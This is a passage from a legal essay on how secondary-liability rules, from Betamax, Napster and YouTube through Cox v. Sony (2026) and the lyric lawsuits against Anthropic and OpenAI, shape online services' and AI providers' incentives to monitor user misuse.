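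The ruling could not have discouraged Sony from monitoring its users, because Sony had nothing to monitor. It had surveyed several hundred owners for the lawsuit, but a survey gives only general knowledge of how people use a machine. The ruling did affect design, because after 1984 Sony had no legal reason to omit the fast-forward button, which helped viewers skip advertisements, or to let broadcasters block recording with a scrambled signal.

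Stevens also contrasted Sony's position with a trademark rule under which a manufacturer can be liable if it keeps supplying a particular merchant it knows is mislabeling the goods. Sony, he noted, did not supply "identified individuals known by it to be engaging in continuing infringement". An internet service that deals with its customers through accounts can easily end up serving such individuals.

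### Napster's index and Aimster's encryption

Napster, which offered free software for swapping music, had the continuing contact with its users that Sony lacked. The software sent the names of the songs on each user's computer to Napster's servers, which combined them into a searchable index. When a user picked a song, the file went directly to their computer from another user's. Up to 87% of the files on offer may have been under copyright.

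In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, Judge Beezer (2001) based contributory liability on specific knowledge. An operator that learns of particular infringing material on its system and leaves it there is liable, but one without such information is not liable merely because the system allows infringement. Napster met this test because the record industry's trade association had told it about more than 12,000 infringing files, some of which were still available. Its search index also gave it control, since it could search for a song as easily as its users could and block anyone offering it.

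The trial judge had found further proof of knowledge in a document by Sean Parker, one of Napster's founders. Parker wrote of the need to remain ignorant of users' real names and internet addresses, since they were exchanging pirated music. He planned to avoid information, apparently for legal reasons, and the document became evidence against the company. The plaintiffs would have had less evidence if he had not written the plan down.

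Napster also faced vicarious liability, which does not depend on knowledge. Beezer wrote that a company must use its right to police its system "to its fullest extent", but he limited this duty to what the system could detect. Napster's servers read file names but not the music, so Napster had to police the names. Copyright owners had to tell it which works and files to block. According to Ochoa, Napster could not comply with the resulting court order, and it shut down.

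If an operator must police only what it can see, anyone planning a successor to Napster could reduce their duty by designing the service so that they see less of what users do.

Aimster, a file-sharing service that ran on top of instant messaging, matched users through a central server but encrypted everything they sent each other. Its owner, John Deep, argued that he therefore could not know which songs they were copying. Judge Richard Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, treated the encryption as willful blindness. Posner reasoned that Deep surely suspected that his users, perhaps all of them, were infringers, and that he could not escape liability by using encryption to avoid learning the details.

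The Aimster decision came eight years before *Global-Tech*, but Aimster would probably meet its test too. The encryption was a deliberate step, and Deep's suspicion of users in general was strong enough to apply to almost any one of them. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted songs as examples, and the company offered no evidence that anyone had used the service lawfully. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot has no such suspicion about most of its users.

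Posner wrote that privacy has social value and that an encrypted messaging service is not automatically a contributory infringer when its customers swap music. Aimster might have justified its design by showing that hiding messages from the company added important value or significantly reduced costs, but it presented no evidence of either. Princeton CITP's commentary *Aimster Loses* noted that the court seemed unimpressed by Aimster's lawyers. The decision upheld a preliminary order based on limited evidence, so it is weak authority against a company that encrypts its service and can explain why.

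The record companies argued that the Betamax decision should not protect services at all, because a service, unlike a seller of machines, can watch its customers and cut off the infringers. Under their rule, knowledge of infringement would be enough for liability. Posner agreed that the ability to prevent infringement mattered, but he did not think it was decisive. AOL's messaging service also carried some pirated files, and the record companies' rule might force AOL to close the service if finding those files were very burdensome. Where infringement was substantial, Posner instead required the provider to show that reducing it would have been disproportionately costly, and Aimster lost partly because it did not show this. His test is close to a reasonable-care standard, and it gives a company a reason to find out what monitoring would cost.

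### Software with no view of its users

Grokster and StreamCast went further than Aimster by removing the central server from searches, so neither company could see who was copying what. Grokster's software turned some users' computers into temporary indexes. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, passed each search request from one user's computer to the next.

The federal appeals court in California ruled for both companies in 2004. It held that they were not contributory infringers, because they had no specific knowledge of infringement at a time when they could do anything about it. They were not vicariously liable either, because they did not monitor or control the use of their software and had no duty to. The software's design had apparently avoided both kinds of liability that closed Napster.

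Ochoa writes that the two companies were trying to avoid Napster's fate, and the timing supports this. In the law-course notes *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*, Seltzer likewise describes programmers turning quickly to decentralized designs after the order against Napster, and asks students whether this was culpable or just sensible risk management. There were also technical reasons for the change. A network without central servers is cheaper to run and harder to disable, and universities and government agencies used such networks too.

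The companies still knew a good deal. A statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files on Grokster's network were copyrighted, and the copyright owners sent the companies notice of 8 million files. The companies answered e-mails from users who wanted help playing pirated films, though Grokster's founder said he often had not read these e-mails fully. StreamCast's executives counted how many songs by certain commercial artists were available on the network, because more songs meant more users. Yet StreamCast turned down another firm's offer to help it monitor infringement, and it blocked the internet addresses of outsiders it thought were monitoring its network. It collected information that helped it sell advertising and avoided information that would only have documented infringement, as Hamdani's theory about the cost of ignorance predicts.

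In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously set aside the companies' victory. Justice Souter's opinion based liability on intent: a company that distributes a product with the object of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps, is liable for the infringement that results. A company can have that object without knowing of any specific infringing file, so the decentralized design was no defense. As evidence of intent, Souter cited the companies' efforts to win over Napster's former users, their advertising revenue, which rose with use, and their failure to develop any filter.

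Footnote 12 limited the last point. Without other evidence of intent, a court could not hold a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product had substantial lawful uses. The failure to filter therefore mattered only because there was other evidence of intent. Seltzer reports that after the case returned to the trial court, the judge held that StreamCast had induced infringement.

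This result punished StreamCast for what it promoted, but did little to discourage companies from staying ignorant of what their users did. A more discreet company could have distributed the same software without mentioning Napster and had a fair chance of winning, though the justices left unclear how good a chance. Three thought Grokster and StreamCast had not shown enough lawful use to qualify for the Betamax protection without a trial, three thought they had, and the other three did not say.

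### The safe harbor for hosts

In 1998, before any of the file-sharing decisions, Congress had created a safe harbor for companies that host material posted by their users. It forms part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Ochoa sets out the conditions. A host must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and must reasonably carry it out. It loses protection for infringing material if it

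- actually knows that the material infringes and does not remove it promptly;
- is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, known as "red flag" knowledge, and does not remove it promptly;
- receives a proper notice from the copyright owner and does not remove it promptly; or
- profits directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.

Section 512(m) of the act adds that a host does not have to monitor its service or look for signs of infringement to qualify for the safe harbor. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes the result as a division of labor in which copyright owners search for infringing material and hosts remove it.

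This is close to the knowledge rule with an excuse for reasonable steps in the earlier worked example, which removed the penalty for looking but not the cost. The act also leaves a host some legal risk, because the host may hesitate over material it would otherwise never have seen.

That risk influenced YouTube in its first year. According to e-mails that Viacom later filed in its lawsuit against YouTube, co-founder Chad Hurley asked his colleagues in September 2005 to remove a link that let users flag videos as copyrighted. He worried that YouTube could be liable if it received such complaints and left the videos up. This is only one message, which Viacom picked from a large record, and ordinary users are often poor judges of whether a video is licensed. But it is rare direct evidence of the effect that critics of knowledge-based rules describe.

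Human review can create a different problem, because the safe harbor covers only material stored at the direction of a user. In 2017 a federal appeals court considered a case against LiveJournal, whose volunteer moderators read every submission to a celebrity-gossip forum and published about a third of them. The court sent the case back to decide whether the moderators' role meant that LiveJournal itself had posted the disputed photographs. It suggested that screening for infringement or pornography might not have this effect, so a service takes more risk when its moderators pick the best stories than when they look for violations.

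### Viacom v. YouTube

Viacom sued YouTube in 2007, and its claims eventually covered about 79,000 clips. YouTube's employees had estimated that at least three-quarters of the videos people watched on the site contained copyrighted material, so YouTube would have lost if general knowledge of infringement had been enough to make it liable.

In 2012 the federal appeals court in New York held that general awareness of infringement does not count as actual or "red flag" knowledge under Section 512, because both must concern specific infringing items. A host has actual knowledge if it knows that a particular clip infringes, and red-flag knowledge if it is aware of facts that would make this obvious to a reasonable person. The judges inferred this requirement from the duty to remove material promptly, since a host cannot remove a clip without knowing which clip it is. A duty triggered by general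 awareness would have forced YouTube to search its site, which it need not do under Section 512(m).

The court reasoned that section 512(m) rules out a general duty to monitor but does not protect willful blindness, in which a host deliberately avoids learning about a specific infringement. It also returned the case to the trial judge because internal messages suggested that employees might have known of particular clips. In 2013 he again ruled for YouTube, because Viacom could not show which of its clips the employees had known about and he found no willful blindness to specific infringements. The companies settled in 2014.

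Under this reading, willful blindness can help a plaintiff who shows that an employee declined to open a particular link, but it does not help much against a company that knows most of its traffic is suspect and never checks. ICLE, a law-and-economics research group that favors stronger duties for hosts, complains that courts have practically merged red-flag knowledge with actual knowledge, and that hosts can earn money from pirated material until someone sends a notice. The second complaint describes the incentive fairly, but the first overstates the law, because the New York court kept a real distinction between the two kinds of knowledge.

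### Why YouTube looked anyway

YouTube nonetheless built one of the largest monitoring systems on the internet. In October 2007 it introduced the tool it now calls Content ID. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their works, and software compares each new upload with them. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, or leave it up and either track its audience or collect advertising revenue from it. Google, which bought YouTube in 2006, said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on the system and paid owners more than $3 billion through it.

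Liability may have been one reason YouTube launched Content ID. Viacom had sued seven months earlier, and nobody yet knew how courts would read the safe harbor. But YouTube also had commercial reasons. In September 2006, before the lawsuit, it promised Warner Music a system for identifying Warner's recordings as part of a licensing deal. Stronger evidence that liability was not the only motive is that YouTube kept and expanded Content ID after winning in court, when it could safely have stopped looking.

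YouTube also chose whose works to look for. Some plaintiffs complained that it gave only its business partners access to its identification tools. The appeals court ruled that withholding the tools did not disqualify YouTube from the safe harbor, because the law did not require it to monitor. A company that monitors for commercial reasons will tend to do so for people it wants to do business with.

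Content ID made money for YouTube by turning unlicensed songs into licensed ones, with YouTube keeping a share of the advertising revenue. That is hard to reproduce for most misuse of AI. The pensioner in the earlier example has no reference copy of the fraudulent letter to submit, and would not let the fraud continue in return for a share of the proceeds. YouTube's experience therefore disproves the claim that a company under a knowledge-based rule will never look for misuse, but it is weak evidence that AI providers will look for fraud.

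### Is an AI model more like a recorder or a service?

AI developers sometimes compare chatbots to the Betamax because both have many lawful uses and some unlawful ones. How well the comparison works depends on how the developer supplies the model. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it through a website or a paid connection. A developer can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model on their own equipment.

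| | Hosted model | Hosted model with no stored logs | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can see | Every prompt and answer | Each prompt during processing, but no history | Nothing after the download |
| What it can do about a misuser | Suspend the account or change the model | The same, with less evidence to act on | Very little |
| Closest copyright case | Napster | Aimster, if the aim is to avoid knowledge | Betamax, or Grokster if the developer promotes misuse |

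A hosted model is a continuing service, and its provider can see more than Napster could, because the model has to process the whole prompt to answer it, while Napster's servers handled only the names of songs. Stevens's point about the moment of sale therefore does not apply to the provider, but his point about lawful uses still does. That point now matters more in contributory copyright cases, because the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) required proof of intent even where the service had continuing customers.

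The DMCA's division of labor also fits hosted models badly. Record companies could search Napster for their own songs, and Viacom could search YouTube. Nobody outside the provider can search a stranger's conversations with a chatbot, so the victim of a fraud usually learns of it only after losing the money. If the provider does not look, there may be no one to send it a notice.

Publishing weights is much closer to selling a recorder. The developer knows that some people will misuse the model but cannot see who they are, so a case against it has to rest on what it knew and did before release. The comparison is imperfect because users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards and then share the altered copy, which few Betamax owners could have done with their machines. Another company may also run the published weights as a service, and it can then observe its customers' use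 of the model in a way the developer cannot.

Sony could not practically have offered the Betamax as a service it monitored, but an AI developer can often choose between hosting a model and publishing it. A rule that requires specific knowledge gives a developer little reason to prefer publishing, because a host that never looks is already fairly safe from liability. Rules that make a company police whatever it can see, as Napster had to, give developers more reason to publish. In the worked example, a host under a reasonable-care rule pays $1.1 million to monitor and respond, while a developer that published its weights would pay nothing if the rule covered only companies with ongoing access to their users' activity. Most leading developers would still host their best models because they earn their revenue by charging for access, but a developer with little such revenue could do as Grokster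 did and release a product it cannot monitor.

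## Cox v. Sony, and the filters that were held against Anthropic

Anthropic uses filters, called guardrails, to stop its chatbot Claude from reproducing song lyrics. In October 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that allegations about those filters were enough to suggest that Anthropic knew its users were infringing copyright. Critics of knowledge-based rules worry about this use of safeguards as evidence of knowledge. After the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony* less than six months later, that kind of knowledge was no longer enough for contributory copyright liability.

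### The publishers' first complaint

Eight music publishers, including Concord and several Universal companies, sued Anthropic over the lyrics of 500 songs. They claimed that Anthropic infringed directly by copying the lyrics to train Claude and reproducing them in Claude's answers. They also claimed that users who got lyrics from Claude infringed, and that Anthropic was contributorily and vicariously liable for their infringement.

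Anthropic argued in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that the publishers had not identified any infringement by a user or alleged that the company knew of specific infringing acts. Judge Eumi Lee agreed in March 2025 and dismissed both secondary claims, but let the publishers try again. According to *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the complaint alleged only that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for lyrics. At the hearing, the publishers seemed to acknowledge that they or their investigators had typed at least some of their example prompts. Judge Lee did not decide whether an investigator's prompt could count as infringement by a third party.

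Unlike the record companies that searched Napster, the publishers could not see what other people were getting from Claude. They needed facts from Anthropic's records to describe infringement by real users, and the guardrails gave them reason to think such records existed.

Before the dismissal, the two sides had agreed that Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails on its current models. This settled the part of the publishers' request for an emergency order that concerned Claude's answers. Anthropic could therefore no longer remove the filters that the publishers were about to use against it.

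### Four inferences from the guardrails

The publishers filed a new complaint in April 2025. That October, Judge Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let it proceed in her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). She applied a version of the specific-knowledge rule from the Napster case under which it also matters whether the operator could have taken simple measures to prevent further damage. Anthropic disputed only whether it had the necessary knowledge.

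The publishers offered five arguments that it did, and Judge Lee needed only the one about guardrails. She drew on four allegations:

1. Anthropic built its early guardrails because it had already found specific answers in which Claude reproduced the publishers' lyrics.
2. While developing and improving the guardrails, it collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, including some that contained those lyrics.
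3. Each time a request for the lyrics triggered a guardrail, Anthropic became aware of that particular request.
4. When it studied how people used Claude, it examined users' efforts to get around the guardrails and cases in which the guardrails failed and Claude produced infringing text.

The third allegation is the closest to an ordinary monitoring alert and the weakest evidence of infringement. When a guardrail works, Claude refuses the request, so the alert shows that somebody tried to get lyrics and failed. The alert may also go into a database that no employee reads. Judge Lee did not discuss whether such an automatic record gives a company actual knowledge before a person has looked at it. That question matters a great deal to a provider whose software flags far more conversations than its staff can review.

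The first and fourth allegations are stronger, because they concern lyrics that Claude allegedly produced and Anthropic allegedly found. The fourth is also the most worrying for safety work, because developers improve a filter by studying its failures, and on this reasoning each failure a developer studies is another infringement the developer knows about.

Judge Lee ruled on the complaint alone, so she had to assume that the publishers' factual allegations were true and ask whether they would support a claim. Anthropic replied that the allegations about its guardrails were "not true", and she said that the parties could return to the facts later. They never did on this claim, because the publishers withdrew it before she could rule on the evidence. No court has found that Anthropic's guardrails gave it knowledge of infringement.

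Anthropic's guardrails revived only the contributory claim, so Complete Music Update's headline, *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers*, goes a little too far. The vicarious claim does not depend on knowledge. It survived because the publishers alleged that Anthropic is paid each time a user asks for their lyrics, and paid again when its paid API for software developers produces them.

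It is also unclear how much worse off Anthropic was for having guardrails. Judge Lee did not reach the publishers' four other arguments about knowledge, so a provider without filters might have lost too. She also left open whether "reason to know" would be enough, which she called unsettled. If it were enough, a provider without filters would have been much less safe from liability.

### Reason to investigate

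A judge in New York had already taken the broader view of knowledge. *The New York Times*, the *Daily News* and other news organizations had sued OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing in part that users of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were obtaining copies of their articles. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let their contributory infringement claims proceed. In his view, the two companies had reason to investigate and uncover infringement by users (Miller, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft had reason to investigate copyright infringement, US judge says*).

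Stein relied on evidence from outside the companies. The *Times* alone had supplied more than 100 pages of examples of the chatbots reproducing its work. He combined these with allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). His ruling, like Judge Lee's, concerned only what the plaintiffs had alleged.

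Stein's approach is better for monitoring than a rule that counts only actual knowledge, but it depends on a public sign of trouble. A newspaper can ask a chatbot for the newspaper's articles and publish the results, but the pensioners in the earlier fraud example could not have tested the chatbot for letters a stranger was going to send them. The provider might therefore have had no particular reason to investigate.

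### A billion-dollar verdict against an internet provider

Cox Communications sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects people sharing pirated music and traces them to an internet address. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices in about two years. Cox could match each address to an account, but it could not tell which person in a household, coffee shop or dormitory had infringed.

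Cox did not have to monitor anyone to learn all this, because the copyright owners looked for infringement and sent Cox notices of what they found. The dispute was about how Cox responded. It warned a subscriber after the second notice. After further notices, it cut off access until the subscriber answered the warning, and later until the subscriber phoned. After 13 notices, it could close the account.

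During the period covered by the lawsuit, Cox closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. The music companies also cited messages in which employees complained about the notices and said they would rather keep the subscribers' money. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement reported to it. Both sets of figures could be accurate, since a household that stops after one warning never reaches a thirteenth notice. The contrast with unpaid bills still fits Hamdani's theory, because an internet provider loses money when subscribers don't pay but still collects the usual monthly fee from those who pirate music.

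A jury found Cox contributorily and vicariously liable for willfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 per work. An appeals court threw out the vicarious claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that Cox charged subscribers a flat fee whatever they did online, so the court concluded that Cox had not profited directly from infringement. The court upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept serving people it knew would use the service to infringe.

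### Intent after Cox

On March 25, 2026, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them. A company that provides a service is contributorily liable, he held, only if it intended people to use the service for infringement, and a copyright owner can prove this intent in just two ways:

- The company induced infringement, which means that it actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as Grokster had by promoting its software for piracy.
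- The company sold a service tailored to infringement, which means one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. The Betamax had such uses, and so does internet access.

Knowing that customers will infringe and doing too little about it does not satisfy either test. This was true even though Cox had fairly specific knowledge from repeated notices about the same accounts.

Thomas also counted Cox's safeguards in its favor. Cox had repeatedly sent warnings, suspended service and closed accounts, which he cited as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement. The October ruling against Anthropic had treated a company's safeguards as evidence of its knowledge, but under Thomas's test they help the company because they are evidence of its intent.

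They do not help it much, however. Cox would very probably have won even if it had sent no warnings, because the music companies had no evidence that it promoted piracy, and internet access has lawful uses. Safeguards are valuable mainly to a company like Grokster, whose opponents have other evidence of bad intent. A general-purpose chatbot also has many lawful uses. Its provider would risk liability if it advertised the chatbot as a source of free lyrics, or built one that did little but recite them.

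### Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the new rule removed any reason to act against infringement. In her example, a customer tells Cox he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous company cut him off after years of piracy, and Cox can sell him one without risking liability. She wrote that Cox was now free to abandon its whole system of responding to notices.

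Sotomayor's main legal argument concerned the DMCA, whose safe harbor also covers internet providers that cut off repeat infringers. Cox could not use it because an earlier ruling had found its policy inadequate. Sotomayor argued that a safe harbor gives companies a reason to cooperate only if they would face liability without it. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would do nothing under the rule he was asking for.

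Thomas answered that the DMCA creates defenses and does not itself make anyone liable for serving known infringers. He also cited a provision under which a company's failure to qualify for the safe harbor does not count against its other defenses. This is a good answer about what the statute requires. Sotomayor acknowledged that Congress wrote the safe harbor without knowing how far secondary liability extended, and lawmakers can sensibly offer protection against a risk that later turns out to be small. But Thomas did not respond to her prediction about how companies would behave.

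Her prediction follows the same logic as the earlier worked example, but she made it on the day the rule changed, before its effects could be seen. Two weeks later, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress investigate whether providers were in fact abandoning the DMCA's requirements.

Sotomayor's approach would not have solved the monitoring problem either. She would have let copyright owners sue for aiding and abetting, using the standard from *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 case about terrorists' use of social media. Under that standard, a company must intend to help the wrong succeed, but a court can sometimes infer this intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. Cox would still have escaped liability because it knew only which connection someone had used to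 infringe, and the music companies had not shown that it had any way to find out who that person was.

Cox therefore wins under Sotomayor's reasoning because it knew too little. A chatbot provider usually knows more, since it can see the request, the answer and the account that received it. Unlike Thomas's rule, hers would give the provider a reason to respond to infringement it had found, but it would also bring back some of the risk of looking for infringement. Her rule would be less strict for a provider that sells access to its model through another company's app. Smaller internet providers resell Cox's service, and Sotomayor compared them to middlemen whose customers Cox does not know. The app company would be in a similar position, although the model's provider may still be able to read the text.

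The majority in effect replaced the worked example's knowledge rule with the intent-only rule. In copyright, a company is no longer contributorily liable merely because it finds infringement, but ignoring what it finds has also become safer, and a company that never looks still pays the least.

### How the secondary claims against AI companies ended

*Cox* was about internet access, but its test applies to anyone who provides a service, and lawyers in the AI cases reacted within weeks. On April 19, 2026, the publishers told Anthropic that they would drop their contributory and vicarious claims in the first suit. The next day, when Anthropic's request for judgment without a trial was due, they filed Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026). "With prejudice" means a plaintiff cannot bring the same claim again. Anthropic did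 not immediately agree to the withdrawal and instead asked Judge Lee to rule in its favor on the two claims.

By then the publishers had filed a second suit against Anthropic, in January 2026. It covered more than 20,000 songs, accused the company of downloading pirated lyrics through the file-sharing system BitTorrent, and included a vicarious claim about users' infringement. In *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026), Judge Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California observed that this claim used nearly the same words as the one the publishers were abandoning, and told the parties to discuss dropping it with prejudice. According to Wieduwilt's *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*, the publishers dropped it, but without prejudice.

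The *Times* gave up its contributory claim against OpenAI after OpenAI argued that the news organizations could not meet the *Cox* standard, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI lawsuits. The *Times* also tried to bring a different claim against Microsoft, alleging that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and designed it specifically for training OpenAI's models. This seems meant to describe a service tailored to infringement, with OpenAI rather than a ChatGPT user as the alleged infringer. In August 2026 Stein refused to allow the new claim because the *Times* had not shown good cause for amending its complaint. He did not decide whether the theory was sound.

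| Suit | Secondary claim | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers v. Anthropic, first suit | Contributory and vicarious, for users' infringement | Publishers dropped both with prejudice |
| Publishers v. Anthropic, second suit | Vicarious, for users' infringement | Publishers dropped it without prejudice |
| Publishers v. Anthropic, second suit | Contributory, against founders Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann over the alleged downloading | Publishers kept it in their amended complaint |
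| *Times* and *Daily News* v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Contributory, for users' infringement | Stein dismissed it with prejudice, with the plaintiffs' agreement as to OpenAI |
| Ziff Davis, a digital publisher, v. OpenAI | Contributory | Stein dismissed it with prejudice for older models and without prejudice for a list of newer ones, including GPT-5 |

*Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports the last two outcomes. The claim the publishers kept against Anthropic's founders has little to do with monitoring, since it concerns what the two men allegedly directed their employees to download.

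No judge in these suits decided, over a plaintiff's objection, that *Cox* protects a chatbot provider that knows about a specific infringement. A plaintiff could argue that chatbot providers are different because Thomas described internet providers as having limited knowledge of how people use their services and no direct control over that use. Anthropic has more of both. But Thomas's test depends on intent, and greater knowledge does not meet it. The plaintiffs' lawyers had good reason to look for a way around *Cox*, but they evidently did not expect this argument to work.

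The withdrawal of the vicarious claims is harder to explain, because the Supreme Court had declined to review that part of the *Cox* case and Judge Lee had twice accepted that Anthropic might profit directly from requests for lyrics. The publishers gave no reason for withdrawing their claims in the first suit. *Cox* may have discouraged them, but they may also have lacked evidence of infringement by ordinary users. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in its April filing that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the answers in dispute.

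Copyright plaintiffs can therefore still claim vicarious liability against AI companies, and a provider cannot avoid that liability by not reading its logs. Unlike Cox, which charged a flat fee, a provider that charges for each request may have to stop whatever infringement it can.

### If the chatbot makes the copy

With most of the secondary claims gone, both sides in the first Anthropic suit turned to who makes the copy when Claude outputs a song's lyrics. The publishers had argued in their *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed two days before the *Cox* decision, that Anthropic itself reproduced and distributed the lyrics. They had to show "volitional conduct", roughly, that Anthropic's own actions caused the copying and that it did not merely supply a machine someone else operated. Anthropic replied that the person who writes the prompt is the direct infringer. It also cited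 its guardrails in its defense, saying it had long used them and later strengthened them.

If users make the copies, Anthropic is not contributorily liable under *Cox* merely for knowing about them. If Anthropic makes them, it is liable whether or not it knew, unless it has a defense such as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Direct infringement is a form of strict liability, which made monitoring the cheaper choice in the worked example. In that case, a filter that catches lyrics before they reach the user would save Anthropic money.

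Knowledge would still affect the size of the award. A court can order up to $30,000 in statutory damages for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 500 songs, the maximum would rise from $15 million to $75 million. Records showing that Anthropic found lyrics in Claude's answers and did nothing could help the publishers prove willfulness. A company that finds the problem and fixes it is in less danger. Ignorance is not a complete defense, because courts also treat reckless disregard of copyright as willful. Some incentive to avoid looking therefore remains, but it is weaker here than under the old contributory rule.

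At a hearing on October 21, 2026, Judge Lee appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use, and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude might also be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

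In the second suit, Anthropic asked the judge in August to dismiss the claims about Claude's outputs and about the removal of copyright information, and Amodei asked her to dismiss the direct claim against him over downloading. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported in November that she had dismissed claims against both and allowed the publishers to amend their complaint.

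### Later cases and proposals to change the rule

*Cox* also ended most of the lawsuits against internet providers. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that by September 2026 the provider RCN could argue that it faced the last major-label case of its kind. The labels sued RCN in 2019, and RCN asked a New Jersey court to dismiss the case because selling internet access to known infringers was no longer enough for liability.

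Technology companies welcomed the decision. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Welcomes Supreme Court Decision*, a statement from an industry association, said it would give online businesses more clarity and certainty. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, responded to criticism from the head of the US Copyright Office and pointed out that the Court had not told internet providers to ignore infringement. But Sotomayor's complaint was that they could now ignore it without paying for the harm.

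Congress could reverse the decision, because the Court was interpreting a statute. The Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers could write a standard for secondary liability into the Copyright Act and specify how much knowledge it requires. They could also make some of the DMCA's safe-harbor conditions compulsory. A return to the old knowledge standard would make it risky again for companies to search for infringement. A duty to respond to copyright owners' notices would avoid that risk, because it would not depend on what a company found itself. However, it would do little about infringement in private conversations with a chatbot.

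The piracy bills that members of both chambers introduced in the fall of 2026 would instead let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. A provider would have to block the sites a judge identified regardless of what it knew about its customers, and would have no new reason to find out what they were doing.

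## Twitter v. Taamneh: when does serving a known wrongdoer count as helping?

*Cox* is about copyright, but most people harmed by the misuse of AI are suing over other things. For example, a pensioner who lost her savings to fraudulent letters written with a chatbot might accuse the provider of aiding and abetting the fraud. The leading modern decision on that kind of claim is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 for social media companies that knew a terrorist group was using their platforms. The Court's reasoning gives a provider much stronger protection when it knows about misuse in general than when it knows about a particular user.

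### The burglar's bookkeeper

American courts often start from section 876(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs. The rule, as quoted in *Woods v. Cole*, an Illinois case about a fatal prank with guns, makes a person liable for someone else's wrong if he knows that the other's conduct is a breach of duty and gives "substantial assistance or encouragement".

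The best-known application is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). In December 1980 Bernard Welch, a serial burglar, broke into Michael Halberstam's home in Washington and killed him. Halberstam's widow, acting for his estate, sued Welch and Linda Hamilton, who had lived with Welch for five years. Welch had no job, but he went out most evenings and came home with antiques and jewelry. He melted down precious metal in a furnace in the garage. Hamilton kept the books, had buyers make their checks payable to her and falsified her tax returns.

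Hamilton was not at the scene, and nobody claimed that she knew about the killing. Judge Wald's appeals court held her liable for it anyway. She had helped Welch turn stolen goods into usable money while knowing that he was committing some kind of property crime, and violence was a foreseeable risk of such crimes. The court set three requirements:

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrong that caused an injury.
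2. While helping, the defendant was generally aware of having a role in something unlawful.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

To judge whether help was substantial, the court considered the nature of the wrong, the amount and duration of the help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, and the defendant's state of mind.

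Hamilton's liability for a killing she knew nothing about might worry any company that knows some of its customers are criminals. Congress gave such companies more reason to worry in 2016, when it let victims of international terrorism seek three times their losses from those who had aided and abetted an attack. It named *Halberstam* as the framework for courts to follow.

### Platforms that knew and did too little

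On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under the 2016 law. The family alleged that ISIS had used the companies' platforms for years to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda. They also alleged that the companies knew this, recommended ISIS videos to people likely to watch them, earned money from ads shown with the videos, and did not take even basic steps to stop supporters from repeatedly opening new accounts.

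Justice Thomas wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's unanimous opinion in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). He accepted that the family had met two of the *Halberstam* requirements, because ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they played some role in its activities. The family did not meet the third, knowing and substantial assistance, which had to relate to the Reina attack itself. It did not allege that ISIS had planned the attack on the platforms, or that the gunman had ever used them.

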